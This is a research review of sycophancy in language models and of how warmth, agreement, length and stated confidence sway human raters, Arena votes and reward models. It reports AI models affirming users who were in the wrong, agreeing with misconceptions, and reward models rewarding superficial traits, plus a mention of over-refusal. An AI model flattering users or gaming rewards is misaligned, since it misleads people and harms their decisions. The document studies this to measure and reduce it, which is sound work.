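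In the first experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's responses had supported the poster. Each participant read one answer, which was either affirming or disapproving and either warm or neutral in style.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, describes how the researchers produced these versions. The affirming answers were GPT-4o's originals. The model then rewrote them to reach the opposite verdict, using the arguments of a human reply but keeping the original style. Finally, it rewrote both kinds of answer in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend, keeping the content the same.

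The second experiment, with 801 participants, used only the neutral answers and varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written them. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with an affirming or disapproving AI. The table shows the estimated effect of receiving affirming rather than disapproving advice. Trust was measured on a scale from 0 to 7, and the other outcomes on a scale from 1 to 7.

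| Outcome | Style varied | Stated source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

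Participants preferred and trusted advice that affirmed them, although it made them less willing to apologize or change. Most of these outcomes are stated beliefs and intentions, but the researchers also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Participants apologized or admitted fault in 75% of the letters written after disapproving advice and 50% of those written after affirming advice.

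A warm style had much less influence. It did not significantly change people's belief that they were right, their willingness to repair the relationship, their rating of the answer's quality, their trust in the adviser's capability or their likelihood of asking again.

These null results do not rule out a modest tone preference. In the same experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of agreement on rated quality was 0.30 to 0.97, about a third of a point on either side of the estimate. The interval for style should be similarly wide if the groups were of similar size, so warmth could have raised the quality rating by a few tenths of a point without producing a significant result.

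The effect of style on trust in the adviser's integrity depended on the advice. Warmth raised this trust less, or lowered it more, when the answer affirmed the user (an interaction of −0.57, with a confidence interval that just reached zero). Readers may find friendliness less sincere when it comes with flattery, though the experiment did not test that explanation. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues instead gives −0.63 for trust in integrity and −0.57 for the likelihood of asking again, so the exact estimate is unclear.

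Only the first experiment varied both agreement and tone. The second varied agreement while keeping the style neutral. In the live chat, the researchers instructed the AI to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified but did not fix its tone, and affirming replies may well have been warmer. None of the three included a neutral answer for comparison, so the effects could come from affirmation raising the ratings, disapproval lowering them, or both. The researchers found that people often interpreted attempts at neutrality as implicit approval.

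None of the experiments asked participants to rate the accuracy of a factual claim. The measure of trust in integrity includes whether the adviser "is truthful", but combines this with qualities such as being considerate and genuine. The experiments therefore do not test for leakage. Cheng and colleagues provide strong evidence of a preference for agreement, but no clear evidence of a general preference for warmth.

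Agreement can be appealing without a warm tone. Stanford University's (2026) account of the research notes that the AI models rarely told users outright that they were "right", and tended to use neutral, academic language instead. When a user admitted pretending to be unemployed for two years, one model said the deception seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Raters who looked only for effusive wording would miss this kind of sycophancy.

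### Warmth, trust and reliance

Other experiments have varied warmth but measured trust or reliance rather than judgements of accuracy. *Rel-A.I* (2024) studied when people choose to rely on a language model's answer, and found that the model's warmth can affect how people respond to identical expressions of certainty or uncertainty. Reliance measured this way is closer to evidence of leakage than a quality rating is, because the stated confidence stays constant. However, people may rely on an answer for reasons other than believing it, such as wanting to cooperate with a friendly partner.

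In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), one group of participants talked to chatbots that combined three levels of warmth with three levels of competence. Another group talked to chatbots that combined three levels of affective empathy with three levels of cognitive empathy. Each participant had 18 interactions and rated the chatbot's trustworthiness, competence and usefulness, among other qualities. Because warmth and competence varied separately, researchers can test whether warmth makes a chatbot seem more competent, but competence ratings don't measure whether participants thought a particular answer was true.

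*The Decision to Verify* (2026) compares how much people rely on a warm and a neutral chatbot when searching for information. On average, participants rated the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.66 and the neutral one's at 4.78. The researchers note that even the neutral rating was above average, which suggests that people perceive ordinary chatbot language as fairly warm. An experiment with a "neutral" chatbot may therefore compare two degrees of warmth, and so underestimate the difference between a warm answer and one without warmth.

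The direct evidence on judged accuracy is more about confidence than warmth. A stronger test of warmth could combine the same-content rewrites from the *Science* study with the kind of error marks that Hosking and colleagues collected. Each reader would see a plain or warm version of an answer with a known factual error and mark any errors they noticed.

A test of whether warmth makes readers miss errors would need many readers, because people miss most errors even without added warmth. If 20% of readers caught the error in the plain version and 15% caught it in the warm one, the experiment would need about 900 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

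## Patterns in preference datasets, public votes and a deployed model

Preference datasets and public leaderboard votes cover far more answers than any experiment with hired raters. But nobody deliberately varied the tone of these answers, so any link between warmth and preference could come from something else that warm answers have in common.

### What predicts a labeller's choice

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's hh-rlhf preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness (being objectively correct), empathy (showing that the assistant understood the user's emotional state), friendliness, politeness, optimism, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs.

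Each comparison produced a value φ, which was +1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were similar. The researchers then fitted a weight α for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in scores written as a weighted sum. Each weight estimates how much a feature matters when the two answers are equal on all the other features. The formula predicted 71.3% of the labels on held-out pairs, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

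No feature, including empathy, changed the probability that labellers preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of preference, even when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or one of the other features, though assertiveness was stronger in some of these checks. Labellers were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

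This analysis spreads warmth over several features, however, so small effects can add up. An effect of six points corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. In a made-up example, suppose truthfulness had that weight, while empathy, friendliness, politeness and optimism each had a weight of 0.08, or two points. An answer that was ahead on all four would beat a more truthful answer 52% of the time.

The estimates also depend on GPT-4 recognizing errors equally well in every tone. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers. If GPT-4 did the same, its "truthful" feature would partly measure tone, and the weight on truthfulness would include some of tone's effect. Sharma and colleagues checked the feature labels by hand and found similar results when Claude 2 produced the labels, but the two models may overlook the same errors.

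### Validation in requests for advice

Requests for personal advice often have no correct answer to check a reply against. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. It defines social sycophancy as excessively protecting the user's face.

Some of the behaviours they measure concern wording, such as emotional validation (reassurance and empathy without criticism) and indirect language (including hedges and tentative suggestions). Others concern content, such as accepting a questionable premise in the user's question, or recommending ways to cope with a situation instead of ways to change it.

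The researchers collected 1,404 requests for advice from three public datasets, two-thirds of them from PRISM, and used GPT-4o to label the preferred and dispreferred answers. Preferred answers contained emotional validation and indirect language significantly more often. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's premise or gave only coping advice.

People appeared to prefer softer wording but not softer advice, though the evidence on advice is weak. In a separate test, language models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their answers, so most preference pairs probably contained two answers that accepted it, leaving little difference to detect.

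The comparison in the first half used average rates and did not adjust for length or quality, so the validating answers may have won because they were also more thorough.

Preferences for hedging seem to depend on the subject. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers gave cautious answers the lowest quality ratings, but they were judging tasks such as how-to questions. A tentative answer may seem ignorant when the question is about a recipe but tactful when it is about a relationship. Averaging over all prompts could hide both effects.

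### Style control on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for one. The leaderboard applies the Bradley-Terry formula to whole models instead of single answers, giving each model one strength β based on all its votes. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, which ran the leaderboard, tested whether style explained these rankings.

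LMSYS added style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z terms are differences between the two answers in length, headers, lists and bold text, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that difference. For length, z is a normalized version of (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B). Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional, so before normalization a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates the strengths and style weights together, so β describes how a model would do against an opponent with the same style.

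Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit advantage in normalized length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The table shows how the rankings changed.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
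| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On a separate set of hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for first.

Style may not fully explain GPT-4o-mini's original rank. Drawing on a number of the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* pointed to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also to Claude's habit of refusing too many requests. Refusals are a difference in content that the four style features do not capture directly.

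The regression also shows how leaving out one variable can distort the weights on the others. When LMSYS left out length, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with more lists also tended to be longer, so the weight on lists included part of the effect of length. All of these regressions leave out correctness, so the weight on any style that tends to accompany correct answers can include part of the effect of correctness.

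The model strengths, β, provide partial protection because they absorb average differences in accuracy between models. The style weights therefore come from variation between a model's own answers, such as whether it wins more often when it writes more than usual. But a longer answer may also contain more useful content. In LMSYS's example, explaining a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and better, so controlling for length would remove credit for real quality.

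### Adding sentiment to the regression

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the style features. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned each model's replies to one of five tones, regardless of how cheerful the subject was. "Positive" meant friendly, supportive and pleasant, and "very positive" meant enthusiastic or highly encouraging, so these categories are closer to warmth than to sentiment.

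| Tone | Weight, without length and formatting | Weight, with length and formatting | Wins against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | +0.042 | +0.029 | 64% |
| Positive | +0.026 | +0.015 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.046 | −0.026 | – |
| Negative | −0.052 | −0.043 | 36% |
| Very negative | +0.001 | −0.003 | 54% |

Positive tones did better than neutral ones, but their weights were small compared with the 0.238 for length. Adding length and formatting to the regression reduced the weight on a very positive tone by about a third, which suggests that enthusiastic answers won partly because they were longer or more elaborately formatted. Emoji had almost no effect of their own. Controlling for all these features lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the rankings and raised Claude 3.7.

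The effect of tone on votes depends on the prompt. Very negative answers did well, and Chen and colleagues suggest this was because some users had asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me", and voted for the models that obliged. Tone in those contests was part of the request.

Tone can also coincide with errors. The version of the post on LMArena's blog includes a sample answer for each tone. The negative example scolds the user for a redundant detail in a riddle about a girl called Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. It then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. If that answer lost, voters could have been reacting to the scolding, the mistake or both.

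The whole advantage of positive answers over neutral ones could come from a difference in accuracy. Suppose that positive answers are correct 80% of the time and neutral ones 60% (these figures are invented), independently of each other. Voters ignore tone, choose the correct answer 95% of the time when only one is correct, and otherwise choose at random. Only the positive answer is correct in 32% of contests, and only the neutral one in 12%. The positive answer then wins 0.32 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.05 + 0.56 × 0.5, or about 59% of the time, which matches the rate on Arena.

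Even if tone caused the extra wins, the votes could not be used to distinguish a preference for tone from leakage, because each voter gives one overall verdict. LMSYS and Chen et al. both call their analyses observational, and LMSYS planned randomized trials of length and formatting.

### The reward model behind Claude 2

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, also tested the reward model the company used to train Claude 2. The reward model's training data included some of the labels from hh-rlhf.

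The researchers wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, then compared three kinds of answer. The first was a bare correction written by a person. The second corrected the user and explained why they were wrong. The third agreed with the user. To make this third answer persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest.

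Claude 2's reward model scored persuasive answers that agreed with a misconception above corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation above the agreeing answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answers still scored higher 45% of the time. Both kinds of correction were true, so the explanation accounted for much of the difference between their results. The answers also varied in length, detail and probably tone, so the experiment doesn't show how much warmth contributed.

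Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes suggest that persuasive writing can mislead even people with no personal reason to want agreement.

In one test, the researchers used this reward model for best-of-n selection among up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. Selection reduced two forms of sycophancy: changing an answer to fit the user's guess, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The same reward model reduced both further when the researchers placed a request for truthfulness before the conversation.

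Two forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, and it gave more favourable feedback on work the user liked. It was already sycophantic when this stage began, so the reward model was not the only cause.

### GPT-4o and the stages of training

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back its model GPT-4o in response to public concern about sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues measured how GPT-4o treated users, but did not link their results to the version OpenAI withdrew. They used disputes from the Reddit forum in the *Science* experiments, and took the top comment as the correct verdict on the poster.

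When GPT-4o had to give a one-word verdict, it cleared 52% of the posters the forum had blamed but blamed only 5% of those the forum had cleared, so its errors strongly favoured the user. Asking it for direct advice, "even if critical", reduced the share wrongly cleared to 41% but raised the share wrongly blamed to 10%.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had the opposite tendency. It cleared only 18% of the blamed posters but blamed 47% of the others, and its overall accuracy was 68%, slightly lower than GPT-4o's 72%. A model can therefore become less sycophantic by criticizing everyone more, without becoming more accurate.

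GPT-4o also used indirect language in 98% of its answers to open-ended requests for advice, the highest rate of the eight models tested. An expanded study, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found that 11 models validated the user's feelings in 72% of answers to such requests, compared with 22% for people. Preference training is a plausible cause because preferred answers contain more validation, but a finished model's behaviour does not show which stage of training produced it.

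In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of sycophancy in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They ran three sycophancy tests on the versions that developers had released from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, every model's scores were already at least 92% of its scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Emotional validation rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three models.

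Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly each answer in the training data produced it. In the preference data for all three models, preferred answers produced it more strongly than rejected ones. The fine-tuning examples produced it about as strongly on average as the preference data, but there were 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples.

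This measure of agreement may also respond to a warm, cheerful style, even in text that does not agree with anyone. The researchers found the pattern using multiple-choice questions whose two answers differed only in a letter, so tone could not distinguish them. Yet the datasets that produced the pattern most strongly contained many words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while those at the other end were drier and more factual.

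These results do not rule out an indirect role for human preferences. Many of the fine-tuning examples were written by larger language models that had already been through preference training. Their raters' preference for warmth or agreement could have carried over into those examples.

It is also unclear how much sycophancy comes from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. It found that models with only pretraining rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. Yang and colleagues studied a similar behaviour, giving up a correct answer under pressure, and found high rates of it in all three of their pretrained models. Pretrained models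 often produce malformed replies in conversation, so these measurements are sensitive to how researchers filter and score the replies.

Yang and colleagues used language models to score the answers. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes sycophancy research in general for not evaluating how people perceive the answers. A person may see ordinary politeness in a reply that a judge model labels as validating.

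If most validation comes from example answers, a reward model that ignored tone would stop rewarding further warmth, but the policy would keep much of the validating style it had already learned.

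## Experiments that rewrite answers and measure the change in reward

To test a reward model directly, a researcher can rewrite an answer in a different tone and compare the scores of the two versions. Language models can do the rewriting cheaply. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 for two rewrites of each of 25,000 film reviews. But a language model told to change only the tone often changes the spelling, length or claims as well.

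### How RATE cancels side effects

RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues developed, estimates the causal effect of an attribute on the score. They compare it with two simpler estimates. Applied to warmth, the three would work as follows:

- The naive comparison subtracts the average score of the plain answers in a dataset from the average score of the warm ones.
- The single rewrite makes a plain version of each warm answer and subtracts its score from the original's.
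- RATE turns that plain version back into a warm one and subtracts the plain version's score from the score of this second rewrite. It does not use the original's score at all.

For answers that start out plain, the rewrites run in the opposite order.

The second rewrite is easiest to explain with an attribute that should have no effect on reward. Reber and colleagues chose whether a film review starts with a vowel as the attribute, and added typos only to the reviews that did. They then asked GPT-4o to change only how each review started, but it also corrected the typos.

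| Version | Opening words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some of my favorite stars" | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite method compares the first two rows and estimates that starting with a vowel lowers the review's score by 2 points. RATE compares the last two rows, neither of which has typos, and estimates no effect.

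The same reasoning works for any attribute if the score is a sum of two parts. Let A be the part that depends on the tone and on content the rewriter never touches, and B the part that depends on whatever the rewriter may change by accident. For a warm answer, the single rewrite then measures

[A(warm) − A(plain)] + [B(original) − B(rewritten once)]

while RATE measures

[A(warm) − A(plain)] + [B(rewritten twice) − B(rewritten once)]

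If both rewrites make similar accidental changes, the second bracket in RATE's formula averages to zero over many answers, leaving only the effect of warmth.

This argument needs two assumptions. First, the accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o meets this condition for typos because it nearly always corrects them. The condition may be harder to meet when rewriting for warmth, since a rewriter probably adds words when it adds sympathy and cuts words when it removes sympathy. If warm rewrites were 20 words longer and the reward model gave 0.01 points per word, RATE would attribute to warmth 0.2 points that came from length.

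Second, the score must be the sum of its two parts. This assumption would fail if, for example, warmth raised the score of a polished answer but not of a sloppy one. RATE would then describe the effect of warmth on polished text only, because both of the versions it compares come from a rewriter that polishes. Reber and colleagues argue that the two assumptions are enough to guarantee a correct average, but do not claim that they always hold.

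### Tests of RATE against known effects

In the full typo experiment, Reber and colleagues took the reviews that started with a vowel and gradually raised the percentage of misspelled words in them. The naive comparison and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

A second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which estimates how positive a text is, so length should barely affect its score. The researchers selected film reviews in steps, raising the share of long reviews from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and lowering it from 50% to zero among negative ones. As the imbalance grew, the naive comparison attributed more of the effect of sentiment to length. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate stayed near zero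 throughout.

These tests show that RATE removes side effects that are unrelated to the direction of the rewrite. They do not cover cases where the rewriter changes a claim to change the tone, which is the main difficulty with sentiment.

### RATE's results for length and sentiment

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public benchmark. The naive comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. The researchers suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons.

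One short answer about the history of first-person shooter games began in lower case, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored it 0.117. When GPT-4o lengthened the answer, the score rose to 0.155, but when GPT-4o shortened that version again, the score fell only to 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 from the single rewrite but 0.007 from RATE, which compares the two rewrites, because most of the gain came from the cleaner writing.

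The rewrites were meant to change length alone, but the longer answers that people and language models actually write often contain more information too. Reward models may therefore score those answers differently from shorter ones even if length alone has little effect.

For sentiment, by contrast, RATE found larger effects than the naive comparison. But many of the sentiment rewrites also changed what the text claimed, as in the film review where "worst movie" became "best movie". The second rewrite cannot cancel such a change, because reversing the sentiment again also reverses the verdict.

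The problem is more serious in answers to factual or practical questions. The table shows ArmoRM's scores for five of the examples that Reber and colleagues print from Anthropic's hh-rlhf preference data. The last column is RATE's estimate for each individual answer.

| Subject | Positive version | Negative version | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a criminal justice degree does | "prepares you" | "is unable to" | +0.070 |
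| Bouillabaisse as a seafood soup | "a wonderful example" | "a disappointing example" | +0.052 |
| Vegetables and other foods | "unique and exciting options" | "unpopular choices" | +0.018 |
| Relaxation techniques | "It's great to try" | "It's frustrating to try" | +0.008 |
| Smoking a cigarette a day | "enjoying" | "suffering from" | −0.003 |

In the first row, someone asked what the degree offers, and the negative version lists what it doesn't offer, so a reward model should score it lower. Across the ten such examples printed in the paper, the positive version scores 0.020 higher on average, and the first two rows of the table account for about 60% of the total difference. These examples show that the overall estimate of the effect of sentiment also includes the effect of changed claims, but ten are too few to show how much.

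Reber and colleagues also found that sentiment was a poor fit for neutral text. After two rewrites, the phrase "always the same size" in a question about folding clothes had become "annoyingly the same size". Warmth may be easier to rewrite than sentiment, since a rewriter can add sympathy without changing any claim. RATE can measure such a change, but its published results for tone concern sentiment.

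### What happened when answers became more positive

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on several datasets, including hh-rlhf. They also had an earlier version trained on the same datasets except hh-rlhf. Both models have 435 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

Their first analysis did not involve rewriting. GPT-4-turbo labelled the 160,800 pairs in hh-rlhf for 19 features. Two were the qualities the dataset was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and sentiment, that a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then fitted

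score = α + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + …

where each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not, and α is a separate constant for each prompt. They call each β a feature imprint. An imprint of 2.09 for harmlessness means that harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text with the same other features, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2.

Training on hh-rlhf raised the imprint of harmlessness by almost 3 points, from −0.85, and lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Preference training can evidently reduce the reward for a feature of style as well as increase it. Positive sentiment still had one of the largest imprints after training. As with the regressions on labellers' choices, however, an imprint may include the effect of anything that GPT-4-turbo did not label.

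The second analysis tested the reward model with rewrites. The researchers told Mistral 7B, a small language model, to make surface changes to the tone of a random 1% of the pairs (about 1,600) without changing the meaning. They checked the meaning with a text-similarity model, labelled the new versions, and concentrated on those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed.

The reward model had agreed with the human labels on 74% of pairs. After the rewriting, it agreed on 71%. Of the features the researchers examined, only changes in sentiment made a significant difference:

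- When the answer that people had chosen became less positive, the odds that the reward model switched to disagreeing with them were 1.13 times as high.
- When the answer that people had rejected became more positive, the odds were 1.12 times as high. (The paper's sentence about this figure says "chosen", but the coefficient it cites is for the rejected answer.)

Both results are small, but they are what one would expect if the reward model scored positive text higher. If the reward model would otherwise switch on 10% of pairs, multiplying the odds by 1.13 would raise that to about 11%.

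GPT-4-turbo rated the two answers equal in helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of hh-rlhf pairs, and the reward model often gave both nearly the same score. When the scores are that close, a slight change in tone could reverse which answer scores higher while barely changing either score.

Revel and colleagues did not rewrite the answers a second time, so some of Mistral's unintended changes may still affect the results. A text-similarity score may also miss a single word that reverses the meaning, such as the change from "able" to "unable" in Reber and colleagues' data. Agreement with human labels is not the same as accuracy. If people chose an answer for its cheerful tone, a reward model that stopped preferring it after the rewrite removed that tone would be marked wrong.

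### Warm and cold answers to questions about values

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied warmth itself in *EVALUESTEER*. They built 165,888 pairs of answers to test whether a model can pick the answer that suits a particular user, given a description of the user's values and preferred style.

The prompts came from PRISM and included questions such as "Do you consider family important?". For each of 24 prompts, GPT-4o wrote two answers that took opposite sides on a related item in the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. It then rewrote each answer in 16 styles, covering every combination of verbose or concise, easy or hard to read, confident or unconfident, and warm or cold. The large number of pairs comes from combining these answers with 288 invented user profiles, so the results rest on far fewer distinct answers than pairs.

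Ghate and colleagues tested six models. Four were LLM judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), and two were reward models from the Skywork series, trained on preference data. To measure each model's built-in preferences, they left out the user's profile and counted how often the model chose each style.

The models generally preferred answers that were verbose, hard to read, and cold or formal, though Gemini-2.5-Flash significantly preferred concise answers. The preference for cold answers was less consistent. The paper's results section describes it as general, but its discussion calls it significant only for some models.

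Comparing warm and cold answers controls for general polish better than a single rewrite does. Both versions are GPT-4o's rewrites of the same answer, so any polish should affect them equally, much as in RATE. But side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite can remain. For example, a cold version may also be more formal, and then the experiment cannot separate a lower reward for warmth from a higher reward for formality.

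The experiment shows that the models have a tone preference, but it does not measure factual accuracy or test for leakage. The question of whether family is important has no correct answer, so preferring the cold version is neither correct nor incorrect.

In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values on religion, family or abortion but not their preferred style, and the other matched the style but not the values. When the instructions didn't say which to prioritize, all six models chose the answer with the right style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The margin was largest for one of the trained reward models, at 47 points. Testing whether style also outweighs correctness would require answers known to be wrong.

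### Whether reward models favour warmth

Revel and colleagues found that a reward model gave higher scores to more positive text, while Ghate and colleagues found that colder text tended to score higher. Both findings could be correct, because the experiments differ in many respects.

| | Revel and colleagues | Ghate and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Positive sentiment | Warm or cold style |
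| Models | One small reward model | Four LLM judges and two reward models |
| Prompts | Conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness | Questions about values |
| Rewriting | Light changes by Mistral 7B | Deliberately opposite styles by GPT-4o |
| Outcome | Change in agreement with human labels | Share of warm answers chosen |

The first experiment varied positivity and the second varied warmth, which may be enough to explain their different results. Text can be positive without being warm, as in "This treatment is highly effective", or warm but mostly negative in its wording, as in "I'm so sorry you're feeling rough". A reward model that rewarded good news and a professional manner would score positive text higher in the first experiment and cold text higher in the second.

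The prompts could also matter. Formal language may suit a question about religion or immigration, where friendliness could seem like taking sides, whereas many hh-rlhf prompts are everyday requests for help. The models also learned from different data. OpenAssistant's reward model was trained on hh-rlhf labels, while the LLM judges were prompted chatbots whose preferences may reflect the formal style of their own training examples.

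To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would have to score both sets of rewrites with the same models. If OpenAssistant's reward model also preferred the cold answers about values, the likely explanation would be the attribute or the prompts. If it preferred the warm ones, the explanation would more likely be a difference between the models.

### Smaller edits and mixed preferences

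*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller edits to try to reduce side effects. It trains a language model to compare two answers and suggest specific behaviours that might explain why one scored higher, such as "Uses concise, direct wording instead of conversational filler". Reber and colleagues, by contrast, choose an attribute in advance and rewrite whole answers.

A suggested behaviour passes the test if adding it to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that one's. Before any edits, a language model checks that the behaviour distinguishes the two answers and picks out the exact words that show it. The rewriter then changes those words and as little else as possible.

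To judge the edits, two language models rated them from 1 to 10 on 50 pairs of answers.

| Edit | Judge | Ordinary instruction | With the relevant words marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a behaviour | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 9.60 |
| Adding a behaviour | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 9.49 |
| Removing a behaviour | GPT-5-mini | 7.97 | 9.32 |
| Removing a behaviour | GPT-4.1-mini | 8.43 | 9.19 |

Marking the words helped mainly with removal, which suggests that removing a behaviour cleanly is harder than adding it. However, the ratings came from GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the edits, and not from people. The method also doesn't use a second rewrite, so it depends on the edits being as small as the ratings suggest.

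Even after training, only 38% to 48% of the suggestions passed in both directions, depending on the models. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% would pass. The explanations are better than guesses, but any one of them may well be wrong.

When He and colleagues grouped the suggestions for one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they found several recurring preferences, including one for friendly, validating language that makes a reply feel responsive to the user and another for plain answers with little unnecessary commentary. A reward model can therefore appear to favour or penalise warmth, depending on which answers it scores.

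Another reward model, FsfairX, clearly showed the second preference. The question was what colour red and blue make. Both answers correctly gave purple, but one was orderly and the other chatty, ending with "Kind of interesting how that works, right?". The orderly answer scored −0.66 and the chatty one −1.80. Making the chatty answer more concise raised its score by 0.48, while making the orderly one chattier lowered its score by 1.20. Chattiness is not quite the same as warmth, since filler such as "you know" expresses no concern for the user. An experiment that made answers warmer by making them more casual could therefore measure the penalty for filler instead of the effect of warmth.

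He and colleagues also used their findings to correct the reward models. They identified six potential flaws in RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, more formal wording, restating the user's circumstances or feelings, and unjustifiably decisive language. They added these features to rejected answers without trying to change the substance, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the chosen answers.

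Training on the edited answers raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.7% on RewardHackBench, which tests reward models' vulnerability to superficial tricks. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the targeted edits. The edits mattered more in the sycophancy category, where accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.4% with ordinary data but rose from 77.6% to 78.6% with the edited answers.

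### Rewards for stated confidence

The smallest edit in these experiments changes a single number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of an answer, then compared the answer's score with a high number (7 to 10) to its score with a low one (0 to 3). The rest of the answer was identical, so a rewriter could not introduce unintended changes.

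The experiment used pairs of answers from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer. Both ArmoRM and a model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, consistently gave higher scores to the versions with high numbers, for better and worse answers alike. When the worse answer had a high number and the better answer a low one, the models preferred the worse answer much more often than they had without the numbers.

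Stated confidence is partly content, so it is reasonable for a reward model to favor high confidence after a correct answer. The evidence of a flaw comes from the worse answers, where a model that detected their faults should have rewarded low confidence more, though a worse answer is not always false.

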